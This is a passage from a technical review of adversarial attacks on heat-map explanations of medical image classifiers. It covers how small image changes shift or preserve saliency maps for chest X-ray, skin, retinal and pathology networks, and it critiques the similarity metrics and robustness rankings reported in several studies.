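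The networks were a ResNet-152 and a DenseNet-121, both trained to recognise five findings, none of which is a tumour: atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material instead of air), edema (excess fluid in the lungs) and pleural effusion (fluid around a lung). Both networks had an average AUC of 0.88 across the five findings.

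In the explanation attack, Zhang and colleagues searched for a small change to each radiograph that would pull its heat map towards a target map with a square in the top right corner, without changing the prediction. Dombrowski and colleagues had done much the same with photographs. Zhang and colleagues ran the attack against seven explanation methods: the plain gradient, input times gradient, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Guided Grad-CAM and XRAI. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to get finer detail, and XRAI divides the image into regions and ranks them by their Integrated Gradients scores.

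The table gives the average SSIM between the new map and the original map, and between the new map and the target.

| Explanation method | ResNet-152, original | ResNet-152, target | DenseNet-121, original | DenseNet-121, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Input times gradient | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
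| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| XRAI | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.83 |

In every case the new map resembled the target more than the original, and the AUC stayed at 0.88. The search also kept each patient's prediction nearly the same, which an unchanged AUC does not prove because it depends only on how the network ranks patients against each other. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the probability of atelectasis stayed close to its original 58.1% while all seven maps shifted towards the corner.

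The target similarities overstate how well the attack worked. Most of the target is blank, and SSIM is at its maximum wherever both maps are blank. If the square is a quarter as wide and a quarter as high as the image, a map with no heat anywhere would still score about 0.9. The article doesn't report how similar the original maps were to the target, so it is hard to tell how much of the 0.94 is due to the attack. It also doesn't compare the attack with random noise, which is enough to noticeably disturb heat maps on photographs. The example images are more convincing than the averages because they show the heat gathering in the corner. Grad-CAM's maps changed the most from the originals but matched the target least, probably because its grid is too coarse to produce a sharp-edged square.

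The results also differ between findings, which an average over all five does not show. The plain gradient map for edema ended up with a similarity of 0.37 to the original, while the map for pleural effusion still had a similarity of 0.68 or 0.69, depending on the network.

A hot square in the corner of a chest X-ray heat map usually lies over the shoulder or the background, and a radiologist would dismiss it at once. It is good evidence that an attacker can control the heat map, since no disease could explain it. A more dangerous attack would move the heat to a believable place, such as the healthy lung instead of the diseased one. This demonstration doesn't establish whether that is easier or harder.

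Zhang and colleagues also tested whether an image altered to make one method misleading does the same to others. They computed the other six maps for the radiographs they had altered for Integrated Gradients. The plain gradient and input times gradient maps moved to the square nearly as well, with similarities to the target of 0.88 to 0.90, so two closely related maps can agree and both be wrong. Grad-CAM maps moved much less, with similarities of 0.60 on the ResNet and 0.28 on the DenseNet, and SmoothGrad maps reached only 0.27 and 0.34. This fits the earlier finding on photographs that an attack on one type of explanation often fails on another.

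### Changing the diagnosis under the same map

Zhang and colleagues then reversed the attack. For each of the five findings, they looked for a small image change that would flip the network's answer between present and absent but leave the heat map unchanged. They call the property being tested "sensitivity". "Responsiveness" is a less confusing name, because in medicine sensitivity is the share of diseased patients that a test detects.

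The attack lowered the AUC from 0.88 to between 0.01 and 0.05, depending on the network and the explanation method, which means it almost perfectly reversed the ranking of diseased and healthy patients. The average SSIM between the old and new heat maps stayed between 0.76 and 0.88. In one film, the DenseNet's probability of atelectasis dropped from 67.1% to 2%, but the maps still highlighted similar regions.

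An SSIM of 0.76 allows visible differences, so "the same map" slightly exaggerates the similarity at the lower end. A user would still have trouble telling from such a map that the diagnosis had changed, because the map for the altered film marks roughly the same area and the usual rescaling removes any overall drop in intensity.

### A correlation between answers and maps

To put both experiments on one scale, Zhang and colleagues proposed the prediction-saliency correlation (PSC):

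PSC = corr( JSD(pᵢ, pᵢ′), JSD(mᵢ, mᵢ′) )

For image i, p is the prediction and m the heat map, and the dash marks the values after the attack. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between two distributions:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M = (P + Q)/2

KL(P, M) = Σ P ln(P/M)

JSD is 0 for identical distributions and 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap. If a prediction counts as a distribution over "disease" and "no disease", the fall from 67.1% to 2% gives a JSD of 0.28. A heat map whose values add up to 1 is also a distribution, over pixels. The PSC is the Pearson correlation, across images, between how much the prediction changed and how much the map changed. It runs from −1 to 1, and Zhang and colleagues consider values above 0.5 high.

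The PSC was between 0.02 and 0.26 when the diagnosis was flipped, and between 0.01 and 0.13 in the explanation attack. The abstract gives the two maxima as 0.25 and 0.12, slightly lower than in the tables. The 95% confidence interval given for the 0.25 is 0.12 to 0.38, about what one would calculate for a correlation over 202 images.

The PSC is a weaker summary than the AUC and SSIM figures it is meant to combine. A correlation does not measure the size of the changes. If three predictions change by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and their heat maps by 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, the PSC is 1, even though the maps have hardly moved. In the explanation attack, the search keeps all the predictions nearly constant, so the maps have almost no variation to correlate with and a PSC near zero is almost inevitable. That experiment is persuasive because the maps moved and the predictions did not, which the SSIM and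 AUC already show.

### Software from a vendor

All these attacks were white-box attacks on networks the researchers had trained themselves. Zhang and colleagues also obtained a research prototype from a commercial vendor, without access to its architecture or parameters. They used three of their own networks to compute altered radiographs, then fed these to the prototype, which produced its own heat maps. The comparison leaves out edema and covers the other four findings, which the prototype shared with their networks.

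The average AUC of the vendor's prototype fell by a statistically significant 8.6%, but its heat maps changed little, with an SSIM above 0.88 for every finding. This is the most realistic of the experiments because an outsider could do the same thing.

The effect is also much smaller than in the white-box attack, which took the AUC from 0.88 almost to zero. A change designed for another network may affect this one only slightly, which would make it less surprising that the map hardly moves. Zhang and colleagues tried only the prediction attack on the prototype. They suggest in their discussion that its maps may not be robust either, but they did not try to move them towards a target, so nobody has shown that an outsider could make this software highlight the wrong place.

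### Could radiologists see the changes?

An attack on a radiograph matters much less if a radiologist would notice it. Zhang and colleagues describe their changes as very small and usually imperceptible, but the article gives no perturbation budget in either norm. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a pixel changed by one grey level or ten, or compare the attack with those on photographs, where budgets of around eight grey levels are common. The evidence that the changes are invisible consists of the example images and a test with two radiologists.

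Both radiologists were co-authors. One had 15 years of experience in thoracic imaging, and the other had two years of postdoctoral experience in the field. After practising on 150 labelled pairs, each separately reviewed 270 pairs of radiographs and had to pick the altered image. Each pair contained an original and an altered version in random order. Of these pairs, 120 came from the experiment that flipped the diagnosis and 150 from the explanation attack. The more experienced radiologist was right on 121 pairs (44.8%), and the other on 63 (23.3%).

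Zhang and colleagues conclude that the changes are hard to spot and that experience may help. But with two choices per pair, guessing would give 135 correct answers on average, more than either participant got.

Guessing would give an average score of 135, with a standard deviation of about 8. A score of 121 is 1.7 standard deviations below that average, and a guesser would land at least that far from it about one time in ten. The score is what one would expect from someone who couldn't see the difference, and it is reasonable evidence that this radiologist, at least, could not reliably pick out the altered films.

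The score of 63 is nearly nine standard deviations below 135, which rules out guessing. Some of the pairs must share a film if they all come from the 202 test radiographs, and that makes the answers less independent than the calculation assumes. Even if the 270 pairs were worth only a quarter as many independent ones, though, the score would be more than four standard deviations too low. There are a few possible explanations:

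- The radiologist could see a difference but misjudged which version was the altered one. Reversing every answer would give 207 correct, or 77%. The changes would then be visible to this person, which is the opposite of what the test is supposed to show. It would be odd, however, for someone to make this mistake so consistently after 150 labelled examples.
- The radiologist could decline to answer, and the researchers counted those pairs as wrong. In that case 135 is not the right comparison, and 63 correct answers say little without the number of attempts. The article mentions no such option.
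- Someone mixed up the labels when recording or scoring part of the answers.

The article doesn't give enough information to choose between these. The lower score might therefore be evidence that the changes are visible, and it is not evidence that they are invisible. It also doesn't show that experience helps, because a less experienced radiologist who saw none of the changes would have scored around 135. A breakdown by type of attack would also have helped, since one kind of change could be easier to see than the other.

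In one respect, the changes were easier to detect in the test than they would be in a clinic. A radiologist at work sees only one version of the film, and could easily miss a change that someone can find after training, with both versions side by side.

In *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021) asked a pathologist to judge whether breast tissue images contained tumour cells, not to look for alterations. They used 20 tumour images that a network classified correctly before a prediction attack and wrongly after it. In two rounds, the pathologist recognised 17 and 18 of the originals as tumour, and 18 of the altered versions both times, so the changes that caused the network's errors did not change the human diagnosis. The test is small, but it is easier to interpret than the radiologists' scores.

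### When the map moves because the diagnosis did

Several other medical studies show heat maps before and after an ordinary prediction attack, which changes the diagnosis. A heat map ought to change when the diagnosis does, so these studies don't demonstrate an explanation attack, although their images can look just like the result of one, with heat on the lesion in one image and elsewhere in the other.

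A heat map can change even when the image does not, because it depends on which class is being explained. For example, a network's score for "benign" might be the negative of its score for "malignant". Before Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, the map for "malignant" might have a value of 3 at the lesion and −1 in the tissue around it, so the displayed map shows heat only on the lesion. For "benign", the values are −3 and 1, so the displayed map is blank at the lesion and, after rescaling, fully red around it. If the software always shows the map for the predicted class, flipping the diagnosis is enough to move the heat off the lesion.

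Foote and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 network that detected tumour cells in squares of stained breast tissue 224 pixels, or about 0.06 mm, wide. They had 1,157 squares with at least five tumour cells and 878 with none, and the network reached an AUC of 0.96. Every attack succeeded, even when no pixel could change by more than half a grey level, the smallest change that can alter a stored pixel value. They also computed a single pattern of changes that could be added to any image. Adding it made the network miss the tumour in 319 (84.8%) of the 376 new images the network had classified correctly.

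On the original images, the gradient maps emphasised the tumour cells. When the attack made the network classify tumour tissue as healthy, the heat appeared to shift away from those cells. When it made the network classify healthy tissue as tumour, the heat shifted towards the healthy cells. Foote and colleagues suggest that the network was now treating those cells as cancerous. If so, the heat map accurately reflected the network's mistake. They conclude that a convincing map on an unaltered image does not prove that the network relies on robust features, which is a criticism of the network more than of the map. They illustrate the shift with examples but do not measure it.

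*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019), by Ma and colleagues, compared medical images with everyday photographs. In the Grad-CAM maps, prediction attacks moved the heat on photographs only to less important regions, but on medical images they moved it from the lesion to places "completely irrelevant to the diagnosis" (quoted in Computer Vision News, 2020). Ma and colleagues also found that prediction attacks on medical images succeed more easily than those on photographs and are easier for software to detect.

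In *Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), the Grad-CAM maps for skin lesions and retinal photographs stayed the same under attack. One of the networks occasionally produced a very different map, but only for chest X-rays. These observations come from a selected sample of images, so they show only that the heat does not always leave the lesion. The added noise sometimes had the shape of the lesion or the eye, which the researchers suggest could be why such attacks are easy to detect.

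Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, found something similar with chest X-rays, skin lesion images and OCT scans, which show the retina in cross-section. They compared a small five-layer network with a ResNet-50. On unaltered chest X-rays, both were right about 96% of the time. Under the same attack, the small network was still right 88% of the time, and the ResNet-50 less than 1% of the time.

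The small network's heat maps changed little, as they should when the answer mostly stays the same. But some of the ResNet-50's maps also changed very little, even though the attack was not designed to preserve them. Its maps were scattered over areas unrelated to the disease both before and after the attack. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute this to the network's reliance on features only weakly linked to the disease, which an attacker can exploit with small changes. With this network, a clinician could not rely on a strange heat map to reveal an altered image.

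In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) extended the prediction attacks to CheXNet and to networks for melanoma and diabetic eye disease, and found all three vulnerable. They also examined the networks' internal feature maps before and after the attacks, but feature maps are not explanations of a diagnosis.

In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, Xinyang Zhang and colleagues attacked a network that sorts skin lesions into seven types. Their attack changes the prediction but preserves the heat map. The network had won a competition in 2018 and had a class-weighted accuracy of about 82%. For each of the four explanation methods tested, the hot areas before and after the attack had an average overlap of more than 0.62. By eye, the researchers could not tell the maps of the misclassified lesions from the originals.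 They did not test the opposite attack on skin lesions, which would keep the diagnosis and move the heat off the lesion.

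## Which explanation methods resist manipulation best?

Based on published scores, SmoothGrad resists manipulation best on convolutional networks, and AttnLRP does on vision transformers. Both results come mainly from one study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition* (Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026), which ran the same explanation attack against ten explanation methods, with a stated limit on how much the attack could change each image. The study's scores support this ranking less firmly than its conclusions suggest.

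### One attack on ten methods

The images come from MedMNIST, a set of standardised collections for testing medical classifiers. Repetto and colleagues used three of them at 224 × 224 pixels: 10,015 close-up images of skin lesions in seven classes, 109,309 OCT scans of the retina with four diagnoses, and 5,856 chest X-rays of children with or without pneumonia. On each collection, they trained four convolutional networks (ResNet50, DenseNet121, VGG16 and the newer ConvNeXt) and four transformers (ViT, DeiT, PiT and MedViT). All reached accuracy of 91% to 95%.

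The tests on convolutional networks covered the plain gradient, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, and two methods based on Grad-CAM, called Grad-CAM++ and FinerCAM. Grad-CAM++ also uses second-order gradients, and FinerCAM compares the predicted class with similar classes to suppress features they share. The tests on transformers covered AttnLRP and LibraGrad. LibraGrad changes how gradients are passed back through a transformer so that ordinary gradient methods work better on it, and in these tests it supplied the gradients for Grad-CAM++.

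The attack tries to cool down the spots that were hottest in the original map:

minimise (1/k) Σ h(x + δ)ᵢ + λL(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 2/255

The sum runs over the k hottest pixels of the original map, but the article does not give k. L is small when the network is confident in its original answer. λ was 0.0001. The search ran for up to 100 steps on 100 randomly chosen images per explanation method, and kept the best image that still had its original label.

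Repetto and colleagues compared the maps before and after with SSIM, with the ℓ2 distance between them, and with a score of their own called convolution density agreement, or ρ. The idea behind ρ is that heat moving to a neighbouring pixel should count for less than heat moving to another part of the image. It takes three steps:

1. Replace every pixel of both maps with the average of the 3 × 3 square around it.
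2. Divide each map by its total, so that its values add up to 1.
3. Compute ρ = 1 − JSD(D₁, D₂), where D₁ and D₂ are the two resulting maps.

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the chest X-ray experiments, but with base-2 logarithms, so it ranges from 0 to 1. Identical maps have a ρ of 1, and maps with no overlap have a ρ of 0.

The table shows ρ and then SSIM for the ResNet50 on skin images. The last three columns show results for ordinary image degradation, not an attack. The network was 91% accurate on the undamaged test images.

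| Explanation method | Attack | Lower contrast | JPEG compression | Speckle noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.75 / 0.29 | 0.82 / 0.36 | 0.76 / 0.25 | 0.74 / 0.27 |
| Input times gradient | 0.66 / 0.23 | 0.71 / 0.33 | 0.64 / 0.20 | 0.63 / 0.19 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.65 / 0.28 | 0.74 / 0.52 | 0.61 / 0.22 | 0.61 / 0.23 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.62 / 0.47 | 0.78 / 0.73 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.58 / 0.33 |
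| SmoothGrad | 0.78 / 0.62 | 0.77 / 0.62 | 0.77 / 0.61 | 0.75 / 0.61 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 / 0.53 | 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.71 / 0.68 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.83 / 0.78 | 0.83 / 0.78 |
| FinerCAM | 0.53 / 0.47 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.70 / 0.67 |
| *Accuracy* | *label kept* | *90%* | *77%* | *73%* |

SmoothGrad scores best on both measures under attack. Its ℓ2 distance is also the smallest, at 9.5, compared with 17.3 for the plain gradient and about 50 for Grad-CAM.

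Repetto and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad is the most robust method on all three measures: SSIM, ℓ2 distance and ρ. Across the 12 combinations of convolutional network and image collection in their tables, SmoothGrad ranks first or joint first in 11 by SSIM and in 11 by ℓ2 distance, but in only six by ρ. The plain gradient has the highest ρ in four, although they conclude that it is among the consistently more vulnerable methods.

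### Why the ranking depends on the measure

In the table, the plain gradient has a ρ of 0.75 but an SSIM of 0.29, which seem inconsistent. Repetto and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that individual pixels changed while the broad pattern remained. They may be right, but ρ is a poor test of that interpretation.

For two evenly coloured regions of equal size, ρ is roughly the share of their area that overlaps. Once they no longer overlap, the distance between them does not affect the score. For example, a hot spot one pixel wide becomes a 3 × 3 square in the first step. If the spot moves three pixels, which is about 5 mm on a chest film 40 cm across, the old and new squares do not overlap and ρ is 0, the same as if the spot had moved to the opposite corner.

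Grainy maps get a high ρ almost automatically. If two unrelated maps each mark a random half of the pixels, half of their heat overlaps by chance, which gives a ρ of 0.5 without the averaging step. Averaging over 3 × 3 squares evens out both maps and raises ρ to about 0.96, while their SSIM is close to 0. Real gradient maps are less uniform than this, but they are grainy, so a ρ of 0.75 is weak evidence that the heat stayed on the lesion.

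Grad-CAM's maps consist of a few large patches, so chance overlap raises their similarity scores less. Their ℓ2 distances are large because a patch that moves or fades changes thousands of pixels at once. A grainy map with only a few bright points has fewer bright pixels to change, so its ℓ2 distance tends to be smaller. Under JPEG compression, for example, Grad-CAM++ scores better than SmoothGrad on ρ and SSIM in the table, but its ℓ2 distance is 25.9, compared with 9.6 for SmoothGrad.

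None of the three measures records whether the heat left the lesion. Someone choosing a method to guide biopsies would want that figure first.

### Ordinary image degradation

A heat map can also move when nobody has tampered with the image. Repetto and colleagues lowered the contrast of every test image, compressed it as a JPEG, or added speckle, a grainy noise that can come from the sensor. They used software from MedMNIST-C, a benchmark with eleven kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, according to *BioFuse*, a study of combined biomedical image models. They do not say which level they chose.

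Lowering the contrast of skin images reduced the ResNet50's accuracy by only one percentage point, but the plain gradient maps had an SSIM of 0.36. On chest X-rays, JPEG compression did not reduce VGG16's accuracy, which was 95% on the original films and 96% on the compressed ones. Yet the Integrated Gradients maps had an average SSIM of 0.44 and the plain gradient maps 0.35.

Accuracy can hold steady even when some patients' diagnoses change, because corrected errors can offset new ones. Unlike the attack, the degradation tests include images whose diagnosis changed. On skin images, JPEG compression and speckle noise cut the ResNet50's accuracy to 77% and 73%, so some of the heat map movement in those columns is appropriate, since a heat map should change when the diagnosis does.

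Grad-CAM++ withstood degradation best by ρ and SSIM, probably because its grid is too coarse to react to much of the fine noise. But under attack, its SSIM on the ResNet50 fell to 0.53. A hospital worried about tampering would therefore choose a different method than a hospital worried about compression.

Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, looked more closely at how the damage builds up. They trained four networks to recognise malaria parasites in images of single blood cells, using 27,560 images for training and 15,832 for testing. They then took 50 correctly classified images per class and added Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white pixels) or blur, at six levels each. To compare maps they used Spearman's rank correlation, which checks whether two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance. (They write it as ρ too, but it is unrelated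 to Repetto's score.)

Grad-CAM's correlation stayed above 0.9 under mild corruption but fell as the corruption increased. At a noise level of 0.05, the hot region was fainter and more spread out but still in place, and at 0.5 it had moved well away. Blur did less harm than noise, presumably because a blurred parasite keeps its rough shape. Kanamugire and Djoumessi say that none of their four explanation methods is robust, but the stability results they plot are for Grad-CAM.

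They also found that a network's confidence fell before its accuracy did. At the first three levels of salt-and-pepper noise, ResNet-18 still classified every image correctly, but its confidence had dropped to about 94%. The stability of the maps followed confidence fairly closely, so the researchers suggest sending low-confidence images to a person for review. This is sensible for a cheap microscope, but it offers little protection against an explanation attack, which can keep both the label and the confidence steady.

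### Was the attack equally strong against every method?

An explanation method can withstand an attack because it is robust or because the attack was poorly suited to it. The ResNet50 table gives some reason to suspect that the attack was poorly suited.

The attack damaged Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and FinerCAM maps more than any of the three degradations did, even though it changed no pixel by more than two grey levels. It damaged maps from the plain gradient, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT about as much as JPEG compression did. That is still a lot of damage for so small a change, but these maps are easily disturbed. The article has no comparison with random noise of the same size, so it is hard to say how much the search itself contributed.

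One possible explanation is that the search has almost no gradient to follow when it targets gradient maps on a ReLU network, which is why Ghorbani's and Dombrowski's groups searched on softplus copies of their networks. Repetto and colleagues don't describe using such a copy, and ResNet50, DenseNet121 and VGG16 all use ReLU. Grad-CAM and related methods avoid this problem because their maps include the network's feature maps, which respond to small changes in the image.

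ConvNeXt uses a smooth function instead of ReLU, so its results partly check whether ReLU is the problem. On skin images, the attack lowered the plain gradient's ρ on ConvNeXt to 0.49, compared with 0.69 after JPEG compression. On the ResNet50, the attack and JPEG compression gave almost equal values. But Integrated Gradients and input times gradient did not show a similar drop on ConvNeXt, so the ReLU problem can't fully explain the results. Repetto and colleagues have published their code, and rerunning the attack on copies of the models that use softplus instead of ReLU would be a useful test.

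SmoothGrad's row is odd in a different way, because its scores barely change across the four columns. Its ρ is between 0.75 and 0.78 and its SSIM is 0.61 or 0.62, whether the disturbance was an invisible attack or speckle noise that lowered the network's accuracy by 18 percentage points. The ResNet50 results for chest X-rays are similar, with a ρ of 0.74 to 0.76 throughout, although speckle noise cut accuracy from 94% to 64%.

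SmoothGrad adds new random noise each time it runs, so two maps of the same unaltered image also differ. If that difference alone produces a ρ of about 0.77, these scores mostly measure SmoothGrad's randomness. Running it twice on each original would test this, but the article doesn't report such a test, the noise level or the number of noisy copies. SmoothGrad's scores on VGG16 vary more between disturbances, and on other networks they worsened as the attack budget rose from 1/255 to 16/255. So the attack has an effect, but at 2/255 on the ResNet50 it may be too small to distinguish from this randomness.

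### The conflict over SmoothGrad

Jiajin Zhang and colleagues shifted SmoothGrad maps of chest X-rays towards a square in the corner, which suggests that SmoothGrad doesn't resist manipulation.

The two results disagree less than they appear to. Zhang's attacked SmoothGrad maps had a similarity of 0.51 to the originals, compared with 0.64 on ResNet50 and 0.74 on DenseNet121 in Repetto's chest X-ray experiments. The remaining gap could be due to the size of the image changes, since Zhang's article doesn't state a limit on them. It could also be due to the attacks' different goals. An attack meant to copy a whole target map has a target value for every pixel, while Repetto's only tries to lower the values of the hottest pixels, regardless of where the heat moves.

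SmoothGrad's resistance also depends on whether the attack accounts for its noise. The random noise changes the map at every step of the attacker's search, which gives the search contradictory directions unless it averages over enough noisy copies. Zhang's group succeeded when they attacked SmoothGrad directly, but images they had altered to attack Integrated Gradients barely shifted the SmoothGrad maps. SmoothGrad may therefore hinder an attacker who expects another method more than one who knows that the software uses it.

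Adding noise that is much larger than the attack at each pixel doesn't guarantee that SmoothGrad will resist it. A typical noise level of 15% of the brightness range is 38 grey levels, while the attack changes each pixel by two at most. But the noise is random, whereas the attack changes all the pixels in a coordinated way. In the earlier example of a single unit with a weight of +1/224 or −1/224 on each of 50,176 pixels, the noise typically shifts the unit's input by only 0.15, because most of the contributions cancel. The attack can shift it by 1.76, nearly twelve times as much. A deep network is more complex than a single unit, so this example doesn't prove that SmoothGrad is easy to fool.

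Limited guarantees exist. Anani and colleagues describe earlier work that uses added noise to calculate a lower limit on how similar the attacked and original maps must remain. This limit holds for every attack up to a set amount of image change, including attacks nobody has tried. Repetto's scores, by contrast, come from one search, so a better search could lower them.

### Transformers

Repetto and colleagues compared only two explanation methods on transformers because they judged that some of the other methods have limitations there. The table gives ρ and SSIM for ViT, the standard transformer design.

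| Images | AttnLRP, attack | LibraGrad, attack | AttnLRP, JPEG | LibraGrad, JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 0.87 / 0.95 | 0.84 / 0.59 | 0.59 / 0.76 | 0.79 / 0.42 |
| Retina | 0.96 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.59 | 0.84 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 0.61 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.58 / 0.27 | 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.86 / 0.69 |

Under attack, AttnLRP had a higher SSIM than LibraGrad in all 12 combinations of four transformers and three image collections, and a higher ρ in 11 of them. The exception was DeiT on skin images, where AttnLRP's ρ was 0.70 and LibraGrad's was 0.76. LibraGrad did worst on MedViT, with a ρ of 0.29 for skin lesions.

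The preprint reports the transformer results twice, and some values differ. LibraGrad's ρ for PiT on skin images is 0.75 in one version and 0.50 in the other. AttnLRP's is 0.85 in both, so it scores higher than LibraGrad whichever version is correct.

After JPEG compression, LibraGrad had the higher ρ on skin images and chest X-rays, while AttnLRP still had the higher SSIM. Chest X-rays were the only collection where the attack clearly damaged LibraGrad's maps more than compression did, with an SSIM of 0.27 under attack and 0.69 after compression. On retinal images the two did about equal damage, and on skin images compression did more. AttnLRP's maps changed less under attack than under compression on all three collections.

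This could reflect a real strength of AttnLRP or another poorly fitted attack. AttnLRP replaces parts of the usual backward calculation with its own rules. If the attack software treats some of those rules as constants, it misses part of how the map responds to changes in the image. The article doesn't describe how the attack handled these rules. Robustness also depends on the network. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) links the robustness of attention-based maps to attention entropy, a measure of how evenly each patch spreads its attention over the others.

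Results for older forms of LRP are even less consistent. *Explainable AI*, a review of neuroimaging applications, describes an MRI study in which LRP-type methods were the most robust to a little added scanner-like noise. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a systematic review of medical imaging, found LRP and guided backpropagation the most vulnerable to noise, with maps changing by more than 40% under minor perturbations. AttnLRP uses different rules on a different kind of network, so neither result applies directly to it.

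### Do other benchmarks agree?

Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, compared 11 methods on everyday photographs and ten MedMNIST collections. They used a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Only one of their six measures is about stability:

instability = max ‖h(x + e) − h(x)‖ over small changes e with ‖e‖₂ ≤ r

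They call it sensitivity, and lower values are better. They describe no targeted search for the worst e, so the test covers small disturbances, not explanation attacks. The table shows selected results for the ResNet-50.

| Explanation method | Photographs | Skin | Retina (OCT) | Breast ultrasound | Tissue slides (PathMNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.477 | 0.322 | 0.220 | 0.276 | 0.288 |
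| Integrated Gradients | 0.350 | 0.334 | 0.307 | 0.462 | 0.319 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.773 | 0.422 | 0.102 | 0.678 | 0.853 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.196 | 0.316 | 0.197 | 0.258 | 0.165 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.575 | 0.385 | 0.743 | 0.470 | 0.387 |

SmoothGrad was the second most stable of the 11 methods on retinal scans, but the least stable on photographs and on five of the ten medical collections. For two of those five, Kowsar and colleagues note that the network put virtually every image in the same class, so those results mean little. On skin images SmoothGrad was less stable than the plain gradient, whereas Repetto found the reverse. The two groups trained their networks differently, and Kowsar's group enlarged small images to 224 × 224 pixels while Repetto's used the full-size versions. Kowsar's SmoothGrad also averaged only 25 noisy copies, so the method's randomness may again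 account for part of the score.

Despite this, Kowsar and colleagues rank SmoothGrad first overall on the ResNet-50. Their ranking averages all six measures, so an unstable method can still rank high. Two of the six are meant to show how well a map locates the important regions, and their values are identical in every row of the ResNet-50 tables, so the ranking in effect counts that quality twice.

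The ranks also depend on the network. On retinal images, SmoothGrad's average rank was 2.33 on the ResNet-50, the best of all, and 7.58 on the vision transformer, the second worst. On CT images, Grad-CAM did better on the transformer, with an average rank of 4.00, than on the ResNet-50, where it was 7.78. Thanusanth and colleagues saw a similar dependence when they compared maps from nine methods on nine networks with doctors' outlines of breast lesions. No method was best in every case, and networks that combine several design principles gave the most coherent maps. The study tested whether the maps agreed with the outlines, not whether they resisted altered images, although its title describes it as an evaluation of robustness.

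A good stability score does not show that SmoothGrad's maps are informative, because a program that displayed the same picture for every scan would get perfect scores on ρ, SSIM and ℓ2 distance. In *XIME3D*, Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026) tested ten methods on CT volumes prepared in five ways, using more than 300 configurations. They found that SmoothGrad and its relative VarGrad responded less to the model's behaviour, and that Integrated Gradients and a variant that blurs the image gave the most consistent and model-aligned maps. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025), however, found that SmoothGrad reliably highlighted the relevant regions on brain scans where the researchers knew which regions mattered, while LRP and Grad-CAM failed.

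Vision-language models, which handle images and text together, have had less of this scrutiny. Kowsar and colleagues tested CLIP, including versions adapted to medical images, but they removed the part that reads text and explained only the image part. In their experiments on medical images, occlusion generally ranked best and gradient methods were less dependable. In *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2026) tested how well such models answer when medical images are corrupted, but did not test their heat maps. Neither study shows how easily an attacker could move a medical vision-language model's heat map, or the box it draws around a finding, without changing its written answer.

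## Is the heat map at fault, or the model it explains?

A heat map that moves may be correct, although this report has so far counted movement against the explanation method. If an invisible change to the image makes the network rely on a different part of it, a faithful map has to move too, and the weakness lies in the network. A better explanation method can't repair an unstable network, so fixing the problem requires knowing which of the two is at fault.

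### When a moved map is correct

*Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the standard stability tests lead researchers to blame the explanation method for weaknesses of the network. These tests rest on the assumption that images that look alike to a person are also alike to the network. In one example, adding random noise of up to 0.05 to each pixel made the network misclassify about half of the noisy copies of an image, and noise of up to 0.06 made it misclassify 85%. The copies still resembled the original, but the heat map for a misclassified copy should look different because it explains a different answer.

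Explanation attacks avoid this mistake because they keep the diagnosis the same. But an unchanged diagnosis doesn't prove that the network still relies on the same features. In the two-pixel example, the score stayed at 0.50 when it switched from depending on the tumour pixel to depending on the corner pixel, and the plain gradient map was correct both times.

The models probably cause much of the instability. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a survey of how researchers define the properties of explanations, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) cite a proof by Tan and Tian that robust models give more robust explanations than non-robust ones. Kowsar and colleagues point to earlier work on gradient shattering, in which a ReLU network's gradients at nearby images resemble one another less as the network gets deeper, until they look like white noise. A grainy, unstable map of such a network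 may therefore be accurate.

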